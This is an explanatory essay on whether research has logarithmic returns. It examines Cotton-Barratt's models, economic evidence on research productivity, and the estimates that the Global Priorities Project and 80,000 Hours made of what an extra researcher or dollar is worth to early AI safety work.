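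A small example shows why these assumptions produce a logarithm. In a hypothetical field, ten problems take 1 unit of effort each, ten take 10, ten take 100 and ten take 1,000, and solving any of them is equally beneficial. Researchers who start with the easiest use 10 units on the first ten problems, 100 on the next ten, then 1,000, then 10,000. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort therefore solves ten more problems.

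People who can judge how hard problems are, but not how valuable, would do best to take the easiest first, which Cotton-Barratt called difficulty-based selection. People who knew both would start with the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty, which he called optimal selection. If difficulties vary more widely than benefits, this ratio also spans several orders of magnitude, and the same reasoning gives logarithmic returns over a middle range, though perhaps not the same range. People who knew neither would have to work on every problem in parallel with equal resources, which he called naive selection. He expected real researchers to fall somewhere between naive and optimal selection.

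Returns depart furthest from the logarithmic rule when researchers work on problems in parallel. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally beneficial problems, the first with a difficulty of 1 and each 1.05 times harder than the last. The hardest has a difficulty of about 125, and solving them all takes about 2,610 units of work. (His total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem.) Researchers working in parallel have solved 16 problems after 200 units, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. The table gives the factor by which the marginal return falls between two levels of effort. Because the benefits are equal, taking the easiest problem first is also the optimal order.

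| Problems in the field | Effort rises from | Logarithmic rule | Easiest first | All in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 to 1,000 | 5 | 4.6 | About 4 |
| 100 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 | 2.0 | About 1.4 |
| 200 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Returns fall more slowly in parallel work because solving each problem frees effort for the rest. By 2,000 units, effort is divided among only the 19 of the 100 problems that remain unsolved. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this mattered much in practice, since growing fields usually take on more questions. He gave the classification of finite simple groups, a long mathematics project with a definite end, as a possible exception.

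A more serious objection is that both derivations get their logarithm from the spread of difficulties they assume. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an EA Forum post, argues that the usual low-hanging-fruit argument largely "assumes the conclusion". The post also considers lines of inquiry that vary by many orders of magnitude in promise instead of difficulty. Total progress then has a ceiling. If the best idea is worth 1, the next a tenth, the next a hundredth, and so on, all the ideas together are worth about 1.11, however long people work. Over a fair range of effort, progress can still look much like a logarithmic curve. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether difficulties in real fields vary as Cotton-Barratt assumed, and he turned to historical data for support.

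### Evidence from established fields

The effect of an extra dollar of research is hard to observe directly, so Cotton-Barratt used a consequence of the logarithmic rule. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise linearly over time. In his example, if funding for medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, each 3% increase in total resources yields 0.6 months. At that rate, resources would take about 23 years to double, and the doubling would yield about 14 months.

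Cotton-Barratt's main evidence was the work of Rescher, who observed that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew linearly while resources grew exponentially, and inferred a logarithmic law. Cotton-Barratt derived his prediction from theory before he knew about Rescher's work, so the match is stronger evidence than if he had designed the model to fit. The match still depends on which discoveries one considers first-rate. Rescher's later writing makes the logarithm look partly like a matter of definition. According to a review of his book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the significance of new information depends on its ratio to what people already have. On that view, knowledge must grow with the logarithm of information.

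Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people in each field. The results confirmed the law except in the early phases of both disciplines, although the relationship fluctuated a good deal. But the result for mathematics depended on how output was measured, because counting new formulas, theorems and axioms instead showed constant or even increasing returns.

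Cotton-Barratt's next example was US drug approvals, which had risen roughly linearly while resources grew exponentially. He acknowledged that the depletion of easy discoveries might not be the whole explanation. Stricter approval rules, for instance, would also raise the cost of each new drug. The data are consistent with the logarithmic rule, but they don't separate its effect from the effects of other things that changed over the same decades.

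Each doubling in the production of a good tends to cut its cost by a fixed percentage, a pattern called an experience curve. This follows from the logarithmic rule if we also assume that effort spent on learning is proportional to production and that independent improvements multiply, so that two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Cotton-Barratt found both assumptions plausible. But experience curves mostly describe firms making the same thing more cheaply, which is fairly different from solving a new conceptual problem.

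### Later work on research productivity

Economists have since assembled much better data. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) cites their figures for crops. Research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing at about 1% a year and maize yield growth, at roughly 3%, seemed to be slowing.

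An equation that economists use for such data shows how this evidence relates to the logarithmic rule. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>−*β*</sup>*I*<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *A* is a measure of technology such as chip density, *I* is research effort at a given time and *θ* is a constant. A positive *β* means that improvements get harder to find as technology advances, and *λ* measures how well the efforts of people working at the same time add up. When *λ* is 1, the equation has a simple solution:

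ln *A* = (1/*β*) ln(*W* + *c*) + a constant

with *W* standing for cumulative effort and *c* for a number that depends on where the field started. Once *W* is large compared with *c*, this is the logarithmic rule, provided that progress means the logarithm of *A*.

Returns to chip research diminish only if every doubling of chip density counts as the same amount of progress. Density that doubles every two years rises about a millionfold in four decades, so each researcher now adds far more transistors per chip than one did in the 1970s. A commentator in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* made this point about the study by Bloom and colleagues, asking why their way of relating research to growth should be the benchmark. For AI safety the natural unit is the chance of averting a catastrophe, and there are no data on whether each doubling of research effort raises that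 chance by the same amount.

Choosing a measure of input is just as difficult. Erdil and colleagues report that Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but could not identify all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it. In a new field, narrow measures of effort can also grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. AI safety had this problem in 2014, when including relevant mainstream computer science could have greatly changed the total. Erdil and colleagues also found that, in practice, there may be no measure of research effort that predicts progress significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. When effort and technology both grow steadily, the data cannot show whether one caused the other.

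They also give the example of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that did not improve smoothly. It received frequent small improvements between 2013 and 2024, but its efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. Cotton-Barratt had to exclude single ideas of that size from his model of a field.

Other economists dispute that ideas have become harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input rose, while firms' growth after accounting for their patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the slowdown to innovative firms having more trouble winning customers from established ones. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since changes in the law affect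 how many patents firms file. But if the market explanation is right, part of the evidence for diminishing returns reflects barriers to selling new products, which would not apply to research on AI safety.

Estimates of the return to research are loose even for AI, which has many benchmarks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure this return as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates they collect for the efficiency of the whole AI training process range from a 3.5-fold to a tenfold improvement each year. If research effort tripled every year, the return would be between 1.1 and 2.1. For older industries, from farming to semiconductors, they rely on the study by Bloom and colleagues and add no new data.

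The evidence makes it reasonable to expect diminishing returns in established fields when progress means percentage improvement. It is much weaker evidence that the curve is specifically logarithmic, because research effort and output have both followed smooth trends that several curves could fit.

### Which kind of problem was AI safety?

Cotton-Barratt's second derivation, which covers fields of many problems, fits AI safety poorly for a donor concerned with existential risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with him, introduces AI safety through issues as varied as privacy, algorithmic bias, value alignment and existential risk from superintelligence. These probably differ widely in difficulty, as the derivation requires, but their benefits also differ widely. To such a donor, a solution to algorithmic bias is worth little compared with a way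 to keep a superintelligent system under control. Cotton-Barratt had excluded cases where benefits are heavy-tailed, and he advised people who faced them to use the single-problem model or perhaps a hybrid.

He applied logarithmic returns to AI safety because nobody knew the difficulty even to within several orders of magnitude, and that reason also belongs to the single-problem model. On that reading, the rule described a funder's expectations and did not predict visible, steady progress with each doubling of the budget. In the example with a range of 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, the first doubling has a 92.5% chance of leaving the problem unsolved. A donor could therefore accept the rule, give early and see no result, which would be only weak evidence against the rule.

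This limits how useful the history of other fields can be. Cotton-Barratt thought the data on whole fields supported his model of a single problem. They can support it if past problems varied in difficulty by many orders of magnitude, because someone who knows nothing about a new problem might reasonably expect it to be like the old ones. How strong that support is depends on whether making advanced AI safe is a typical research problem.

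A research problem may also consist of several parts, all of which people must solve before any of the benefit arrives. Suppose there are two parts, each with the same range of 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and their difficulties are unrelated. Doubling the work on each from 100 to 200 researcher-years gives only a 0.6% chance of solving both. Doubling it from 500,000 to 1,000,000 raises that chance by 14.5 percentage points. So a funder can be just as ignorant about the difficulty of each part and still have no reason to expect logarithmic returns from the whole.

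## How much was one more researcher or dollar said to be worth?

Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling brings the same amount of progress, but the rule doesn't specify that amount, and the value of one more researcher depends on it. Between 2015 and 2017, several people in effective altruism tried to estimate this value.

### The Global Priorities Project's calculator

In August 2015 the Global Priorities Project put an interactive calculator on its website for estimating the chance that one person would avert an existential catastrophe by joining the AI safety research community. Cotton-Barratt supplied most of the reasoning. He had used a similar method in his 2015 report without spelling it out. He and his co-author thought people would find it easier to estimate three separate quantities than to guess that chance directly.

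Users first estimated the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI. They had to allow for all the safety work that people would do in the meantime, so someone who expected later researchers to solve the problem would enter a low figure. Users then estimated how many people would be working on safety by the time anyone built such systems, and what share of the bad outcomes doubling that number would prevent.

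Under the logarithmic rule, these answers combine into one formula. If *R* is the risk, *N* the eventual size of the community and *f* the share of bad outcomes that a doubling would avert, then

chance that one more researcher averts a catastrophe = *Rf* ÷ (*N* ln 2)

Doubling the number of people from *N* to 2*N* removes *Rf* of risk, so each added person removes *Rf/N* on average. The first person added removes somewhat more, *Rf/N* divided by ln 2 (about 0.69).

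Suppose the risk is 5%, the community will eventually have 1,000 members, and doubling it would avert 1% of the bad outcomes. Doubling would then cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points, and one more researcher would have about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of preventing a bad outcome.

The calculator came with a benchmark of 1 in 10 billion for judging such an estimate. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future. Someone whose estimate was much worse than 1 in 10 billion could therefore probably find a better use for their share of that influence. A second suggestion was to multiply the estimate by the number of future lives at stake, but only as a check.

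The benchmark could rule out a hopeless cause, but it is too easy to pass to show that AI safety was a good one. The example exceeds it by a factor of about 7,000. Even with a 1% risk and a community of 10,000, a career would fall below it only if doubling the community averted less than 0.007% of the bad outcomes. A person choosing between careers also needs to know how AI safety compares with the best alternative, and a talented mathematician in a rich country presumably has more than an equal share of humanity's influence.

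Some readers doubted that the new questions were any easier. One said he had just traded confusion about the final answer for confusion about the total risk and the effect of a doubling. Cotton-Barratt agreed that both were hard to estimate, but found it substantially easier to intuit a reasonable range for each. He and his co-author expected the result to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude.

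Another reader thought that work done now would be the most valuable per person, so the community's eventual size might not be a good guide. Some research has to happen in sequence, and having many researchers at the end cannot always make up for a late start. Cotton-Barratt guessed that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten, because a community that was larger at the end would probably have been larger along the way. His co-author acknowledged that the calculator left out how early researchers influence the field's direction.

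This omission matters for the case for early funding because the calculator, like Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, counts future workers in the total. It could suggest that an AI safety career was worthwhile, but not that an early career was worth more than a late one.

### 80,000 Hours' scores

Until February 2017, 80,000 Hours scored solvability, its name for tractability, qualitatively. It then redefined the term as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve, and announced the change in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. Wiblin (2017) scored AI risk on all three factors in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*.

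| Factor | Score | Wiblin's estimate | Meaning of the score on the 80,000 Hours scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | 1% to 10% risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years | Solving the problem cuts extinction risk by about 3.2 percentage points |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million of annual funding | $10 million a year, or 100 full-time staff |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling effort cuts the risk by about 1% | Doubling effort solves 1% of the problem |

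These scores are logarithmic, with two points for each factor of ten. A solvability score of 4 out of 8 therefore means that doubling the effort would solve a hundredth of the problem, not half. A neglectedness score of 12, the maximum, would require annual spending of $100,000 or less, and AI safety was a hundred times less neglected than that. A scale score of 16 represents 10 percentage points, and each one-point drop divides that by about 3.2, so AI safety's score of 15 represents about 3.2 percentage points. This is also the geometric midpoint of Wiblin's range.

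The scores are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the factors. The total for AI risk was 27. In 80,000 Hours' conversion table, a total of 28 means that one extra person reduces existential risk by 0.001%, so 27 corresponds to about 0.00032%, or 1 in 316,000. The three estimates give the same result directly. Removing 1% of a 3.2% risk reduces it by 0.032 percentage points, or 0.00032 points for each of the 100 people needed to double the field.

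This is more than four times the result in the calculator example, even though the assumed risk is lower. 80,000 Hours divided by the number of people working at the time, which Wiblin put at fewer than 100, whereas the calculator divides by the number who will eventually work. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had no general way to allow for problems that would attract much more effort later, beyond considering where resources were heading and avoiding extreme scores.

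80,000 Hours advised against putting weight on the absolute figures and preferred to use its scores to compare problems. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI risk was over a thousand times more promising on the 2016 scores than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated of ten areas. But 80,000 Hours did not believe that the real differences between problems were as large as the 10,000-fold gaps its scores suggested, partly because a very high score might be a mistake. It treated a gap of three points or less, about a factor of 30, as a close call.

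### A million dollars in a small field and a large one

Wiblin's estimates also imply a value per dollar. If we assume a risk of 5% for simplicity, each doubling of effort removes 0.05 percentage points. In a field that spends $10 million, an extra $1 million is about 0.14 of a doubling under the logarithmic rule and removes about 0.007 percentage points of risk. In a field that spends $500 million, the same sum is about 0.003 of a doubling and removes about 0.00014 percentage points, roughly one forty-eighth as much.

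The value of an extra million dollars falls even within the first doubling of funding. The tenth extra million, which takes the field from $19 million to $20 million, removes about 0.0037 points, little more than half as much as the first. The average across all ten is 0.005 points per million.

The same estimates also imply that the field as a whole would reduce the risk only slightly. Growing from $10 million to $500 million takes between five and six doublings, and if each cuts the risk by 1%, a 5% risk falls to about 4.7%. A supporter of early funding could accept this and still give, because a small reduction in the chance of extinction might be worth a great deal.

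Wiblin did not specify whether the doubling of effort would last for one year or continue. If it means an extra $10 million in a single year, then $1 million buys 0.007 points, as above. If it means an extra $10 million every year for 20 years, the same reduction in risk costs $200 million, and $1 million buys about 0.00034 points. The absolute value of a donation changes by a factor of 20, but the 48-fold ratio between the small field and the large one stays the same as long as the doubling lasts equally long in both. 80,000 Hours' conversion table gives the health benefits of one extra person per year, but it also doesn't specify a time period for the reduction in existential risk.

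Together, the choices of time period and field size can greatly change the answer. If the career in the calculator example costs $1 million, that sum buys about 0.00007 percentage points of risk reduction. This is roughly a hundredth of the figure derived from Wiblin's estimates, although both calculations assume a 5% risk and a 1% reduction per doubling. One factor of ten comes from dividing by 1,000 eventual researchers instead of 100 current ones. The other comes from paying $1 million for a whole career instead of $100,000 for a worker-year. 80,000 Hours implies the $100,000 rate by treating $10 million a year as equivalent to 100 staff.

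Wiblin wrote that the field had "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers". If so, the calculation overstates the value of an extra donation, since some of the money would wait until someone could use it, and a person able to do the research was more valuable. The shortage also makes the small budget weaker evidence that the next dollar would be highly valuable, because the budget was small partly for lack of people to hire.

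### Which inputs were guesses

Current spending and staff numbers were the only inputs anyone could count, and even those depended on what counted as AI safety. The rest were judgements about the future. The calculator example assumes a 5% risk, a community of 1,000 and a 1% reduction per doubling. The table shows how its result changes when one input changes.

| Input changed | New value | Chance that one more researcher averts a catastrophe |
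|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Risk | 1% | 1 in 6.9 million |
| Risk | 10% | 1 in 690,000 |
| Eventual community | 200 | 1 in 280,000 |
| Eventual community | 10,000 | 1 in 14 million |
| Share averted by a doubling | 0.1% | 1 in 14 million |
| Share averted by a doubling | 10% | 1 in 140,000 |

Combining the three most favourable values gives about 1 in 14,000, and the three least favourable give about 1 in 690 million. A reasonable person could have entered any of these values in 2015, yet the results span a 50,000-fold range, far wider than the hundredfold gap between early and late dollars that the logarithmic rule was supposed to show.

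The range for the risk is Wiblin's own, and later estimates fell well outside it. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) put the risk at around 10% and reported expert estimates from 0.5% to more than 50%.

The effect of a doubling had the least evidence behind it. For problems that need new techniques, 80,000 Hours usually assigned solvability scores by judgement. Wiblin's 1% is also well below the 7.5 percentage points that each doubling added in the log-uniform example, which ranged from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. For a doubling to add only 1 point, the plausible difficulties would have to span an absurdly wide range of about 30 orders of magnitude.

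There are other ways to arrive at 1%. Wiblin may have doubted that any amount of research could remove most of the risk. He may also have had a brief doubling in mind. If a field spends $10 million a year for 20 years, doubling the budget for one of those years adds only 5% to the total, which adds about half a percentage point in the log-uniform example. Both explanations are plausible, but they have very different implications for a donor considering funding the field for decades. Nearly ten years later, Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, was still using a guess, 5% per doubling, and remarked that nobody had measured the figure.

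Even close colleagues disagreed about inputs like these. Five of the researchers who supplied numbers for Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model estimated how many times more resources safety work would eventually receive if AI took more than two decades to arrive than if it came sooner. Their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the median guess for every input, direct work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as direct work on the later one. With all the lowest guesses it was about an eighth as valuable, and with all the highest, about 150 times. These extremes may not match any one researcher's views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He also warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns was "doing quite a bit of work" in his models.

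A more elaborate attempt had the same weakness. In *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, Dickens (2016) compared several causes with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. He started with a prior, an assumption about how good a typical project is, and stayed closer to it when the evidence for a particular project was weaker. With his preferred inputs, he estimated that AI safety research was 10,000 times as good as the direct effects of GiveDirectly.

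That figure depended heavily on the prior. Dickens had assumed that the typical far-future project was a hundred times as good as GiveDirectly. When he assumed it was only equally good, his estimate for AI safety fell from 10,000 to 119. Adjusting for uncertainty also changed his ranking of causes. His unadjusted estimate for AI safety was about a hundred times his estimate for animal advocacy, but it was much less certain, and after he adjusted for this, animal advocacy came out about twice as good.

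Carl Shulman, who had commented on Cotton-Barratt's report, reviewed the inputs in Dickens's spreadsheet. Dickens expected between 200 and 10,000 people to be working on the problem when someone created advanced AI. Shulman objected that this meant the community would grow many times over, yet in the spreadsheet early field-building had very little effect on its later size. The Global Priorities Project's calculator had left out a similar effect. If early researchers do attract later ones, both estimates are too low for the people who joined first.

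Differences between researchers could matter as much as neglectedness. 80,000 Hours thought that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Its optional score for personal fit ran from 0 to 4, a hundredfold range, which on its scale equals the difference between a $10 million field and a $1 billion one. A poor fit could therefore cancel out a very large advantage in neglectedness.

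The calculator leaves out possible harm, since its users estimated only how many bad outcomes a larger community would avert. Wiblin considered policy research especially difficult because it can easily do more harm than good, for example by encouraging governments to race for a strategic advantage. If doubling the community had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1%, the expected reduction would be 0.2% rather than 1%. If the odds were reversed, an extra researcher would do more harm than good on average.

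### Mistaking average value for marginal value

A simpler way to estimate a researcher's value is to divide the chance that the whole field averts a catastrophe by the number of people in it. If 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of success between them, each seems to contribute a 1 in 10,000 chance. People considering a career in AI safety have made this calculation, but it gives the average value of a researcher rather than the marginal value. With diminishing returns, a field of 500 would have much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000, so the second 500 people would contribute less than the first.

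The size of the error depends on how returns diminish. If they are logarithmic from the first researcher onwards, a field of 1,000 has gone through about ten doublings, each of which added about 1 percentage point to the 10% total. The next researcher then adds about 1 in 69,000, so the average overstates their contribution by a factor of about seven. 80,000 Hours' conversion table avoids most of this error because it divides the gain from the next doubling, rather than the field's total achievements, by the number of people.

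The error grows with the size of the field. On the same curve, the average value of a researcher is 2.3 times the marginal value in a field of 10 people and 9.2 times in a field of 10,000. Someone who compared the two fields by their averages would conclude that a researcher in the smaller one was worth 250 times as much, when the true ratio was 1,000. Using averages therefore makes AI safety careers look better in general but understates the advantage of joining early that the logarithmic rule implies.

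## Does the logarithmic rule hold at the very start of a field?

Cotton-Barratt offered the logarithmic rule as an approximation for the middle of a field's life. He warned that its theoretical basis breaks down at the very start and at the end, and that returns may be higher than the rule implies early on and lower later. AI safety in 2014 was close to the very start, with two organisations spending $1.75 million a year. Anyone who claimed that its first dollars were worth a hundred times as much as later ones was therefore applying the rule where he had warned that its basis breaks down. His own 2015 model is less exposed to this problem because it counts all the resources that AI safety will ever receive, which puts the calculation much further along the curve.

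The evidence Cotton-Barratt cited suggests that each early doubling brings more progress than the one before. If so, marginal value falls more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts, and the gap in value between the first dollars and later ones is smaller. "Higher" returns therefore do not mean that the first dollars are worth even more than the rule says.

### Square-root returns in young fields

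In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler studied nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and found that a square-root law seemed to fit the early phases of both disciplines better than a logarithmic one. Under a square-root law, a discipline that grows from 100 people to 10,000 has ten times as many first-rate contributors. Each doubling of the workforce multiplies the number of such contributors by about 1.4, and the marginal value of another person is inversely proportional to the square root of the workforce's size.

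The study is only modest evidence about AI safety. It counts people rather than discoveries, and Cotton-Barratt thought it unclear how well this tracks progress. Historians may also give more credit to a discipline's pioneers than to the people who came after them. Mathematics and physics were already established by 1800, so their "early phases" involved far more people and inherited knowledge than AI safety had in 2014.

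The same slower decline appears in Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem, where the flat-topped box approximates a hump. On the left side of the hump, higher difficulties are more likely than lower ones, so each doubling of effort raises the chance of success more than the previous doubling did.

Suppose the hump is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10,000 researcher-years and just wide enough to pass his 30% test of severe uncertainty. The table shows how far the value of one more researcher-year, as judged before the work begins, falls as effort increases a hundredfold.

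| Researcher-years rise from | Fall under the logarithmic rule | Fall under the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 to 1,000 | 100 times | 9.4 times |
| 100 to 10,000 | 100 times | 31 times |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 100 times | 100 times |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 100 times | 330 times |

AI safety had fewer than 100 people as late as 2017, so the first few rows apply if the problem is about this hard. If the problem is expected to be easier, centred on 100 researcher-years, the fall between 1 and 100 is 31-fold. The size of the early advantage therefore depends on how hard the problem is, but the logarithmic rule was supposed to work without knowing that.

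### Why the curve cannot start at zero

Under the logarithmic rule, the value of additional effort is proportional to one over total effort, so it grows without limit as total effort approaches zero. A field that grows from one dollar to $1 million doubles about twenty times. If each doubling solves 1% of the problem, as Wiblin estimated for AI safety, the first million dollars solves about a fifth of it. Nobody believed that the first million dollars had removed a fifth of the risk from AI. The figure rises to about 27% if the field starts from one cent, and becomes infinite if it starts from nothing.

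In the single-problem model, giving equal probability to every order of magnitude down to zero would make the probabilities add up to more than 100%. Cotton-Barratt avoided this by starting his box at *x*, below which the model gives no chance of success. Applying the rule to the first dollars therefore requires a value for *x*, and nobody had data from which to estimate it.

One repair is to replace *W*, total effort, with *W* + *c*, as in the economists' equation for research productivity. The constant *c* can stand for relevant work that other people did before the field existed. Marginal value is then proportional to 1/(*W* + *c*), which is finite at zero. The choice of *c* has a large effect on the comparison between a field that has spent $1 million and one that has spent $100 million:

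| Relevant work done elsewhere (*c*) | Fall in marginal value from $1 million to $100 million |
|---|---|
| None | 100 times |
| $1 million | 51 times |
| $10 million | 10 times |
| $100 million | 2 times |

If the mainstream computer science that Farquhar left out of his count had been worth even $10 million to AI safety, the hundredfold gap would have shrunk to tenfold.

### When the first units achieve little

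Diminishing returns need not begin with the first dollar. Open Philanthropy's *glossary of terms*, in its definition of marginal impact, states that the impact of each additional dollar falls "after a certain point". Before that point, each extra dollar may do more than the last.

The simplest reason is routine work that somebody has to finish before success is possible. To put numbers on Cotton-Barratt's example, suppose we add 1,000 researcher-years of routine work to a problem whose difficulty lies anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. The chance of success is then zero for the first 1,100 researcher-years, reaches 25% by 2,000, and rises another 12 percentage points by 4,000. Much later, the gain from each doubling settles to about the 7.5 points that the logarithmic rule predicts. The early work is still necessary, but it leads to a solution only if others go on to finish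 the task.

Organisations also have fixed costs. An institute might spend $200,000 a year on a director, an office and administration, and $100,000 on each researcher. It could then employ one researcher with a budget of $300,000 and four with $600,000, so doubling the budget would quadruple the research. Melanie Basnak, a grantmaker who funds organisations that raise money for effective charities, has said that small groups' costs are mostly staff, so she often thinks about what a particular hire would make possible instead of picturing a smooth curve.

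Researchers may also need colleagues. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) models a research group as a set of people and the working links between them. A group of *N* people has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so four people have 6 pairs and eight have 28. If each person working alone contributes 1 unit and every pair adds 0.2, the first member of a group adds 1 unit and the tenth, by forming nine new pairs, adds 2.8. The effect fades once a group is too large for everyone to work with everyone else.

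Kenna and Berche tested the model on grades from Britain's 2008 assessment of university research. In most subjects, quality per head rose with group size up to a breakpoint and then rose much more slowly or levelled off. They defined critical mass as half the breakpoint. Above that size, adding a person to a small group improves a discipline more than adding that person to a large one. They estimated critical mass at about 6 people for applied mathematics and 13 for physics. In pure mathematics they found no breakpoint and put critical mass at 2 or fewer. For computer science they found three candidate figures, 6, 16 and 25, and attributed them to subfields with different ways of working.

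Kenna and Berche accepted that good departments attract money and staff, but doubted that this was the main reason larger groups get better grades. If it were, quality should keep rising with size instead of levelling off. In a later paper on the same theory, *Academic research groups* (2015), they also rejected the popular idea of a threshold size below which research is poor and above which it is acceptable. Several analyses of citations had found no evidence for such a jump. Kenna and Berche instead support a gradual pattern, in which each new member of a small group adds somewhat more than the last.

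MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, which is just above critical mass for applied mathematics and far below two of the three figures for computer science. Much of its work was mathematical, so the lower figures may be more appropriate. The comparison is loose because a small physics group can draw on thousands of physicists elsewhere, whereas MIRI's researchers had few people outside their office to discuss their work with. Such isolation could make critical mass matter more for a new field than for a new group in an established one.

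Studies of other groups and fields suggest that increasing returns are possible but not universal. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three fields. It found increasing returns at some sizes and at least constant returns at the others, and concluded that some of the groups were too small. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), by Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, adapted models of epidemics to describe how new fields recruit researchers. It found that as fields grew, the number of new papers per new author rose in some and fell in others.

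The number of papers in a field may not show whether it is making progress. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) describes successful fields as forming when many separate efforts merge, both in their ideas and in who works with whom. Fields the paper calls pathological seem never to reach that stage, despite hundreds of publications and many authors. A donor to a very young field cannot yet tell whether its separate efforts will merge, and the value of the first papers depends heavily on whether they do.

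### Why the first units may be worth more

The gold-mining argument for early work still has force, because people tend to find the easy things first. Arbesman measured this for minor planets, mammal species and chemical elements in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009). He used size as a proxy for ease, since large asteroids and mammals are easier to find than small ones, while heavy elements are harder to find than light ones because they are rarer and less stable. In all three cases, average ease declined exponentially over time. His estimated rates imply that it halved about every 28 years for minor planets, 27 for mammals and 93 for elements. The fit was close for minor planets and much looser for the other two.

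These curves describe change over time, not the return to each unit of effort. Zoologists kept describing about 250 new mammal species per decade, even as the newly found animals got smaller, because more people were looking with better tools. Easy discoveries can also have fixed costs. Ceres, the first minor planet discovered, was among the easiest to discover because it is the largest object of its kind, but astronomers still needed a telescope to find it.

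Newcomers to a small field can also reach the frontier quickly. *Below the Surface* (2026) reviews an account by Chu and Evans, who argue that progress slows in large fields because researchers must first get through a vast body of accumulated work. In 2014 someone could read most of the work on AI safety in a few months. A field's first researchers spend less time reading, but they also lack the tools and results that later researchers will inherit.

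The last advantage is that early researchers decide which questions the field asks. Soares gave this as a reason to fund MIRI in 2015. This influence could make a few early papers worth far more than the same number of later ones. It could equally do harm, because if the first researchers frame the problem badly, those who follow may spend years on the wrong questions, and the people best able to notice the mistake may not yet have joined the field.

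### How fast marginal value falls

These considerations conflict, so it helps to compare curves of different steepness. Economists call returns isoelastic when marginal value is proportional to *W*<sup>−*η*</sup>, where *W* is total effort and *η* is a fixed positive number. Setting *η* to 1 gives the logarithmic rule, and setting it to 0.5 gives square-root returns.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy used a still lower exponent, 0.375, to model the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, so that doubling their expected funding would reduce the value of the next dollar by 23%. These charities distribute supplies on a large scale and can absorb a lot of money before opportunities get much worse. Open Philanthropy expected returns to research and advocacy to fall faster, closer to the logarithmic rule, because these depend more on people. It called this a prior (a starting assumption) and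 had not estimated the exponent for AI safety.

The exponent *η* depends on how many opportunities there are at each level of quality. Suppose that donors fund the best opportunities first, and that the total they could spend on opportunities at least as good as *q* is proportional to *q*<sup>−*α*</sup>. After they have spent *W*, the best remaining opportunity has a value proportional to *W*<sup>−1/*α*</sup>, so *η* is 1/*α*. This means that *η* is smaller when donors could spend much more by accepting opportunities half as good as before.

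| Exponent | Total that donors can spend after halving their standard | Fall in marginal value when the field doubles | Fall when it grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 times as much | 65% | 1,000 times |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2 times as much | 50% | 100 times |
| 0.5 (square root) | 4 times as much | 29% | 10 times |
| 0.375 (GiveWell's charities) | 6.3 times as much | 23% | 5.6 times |

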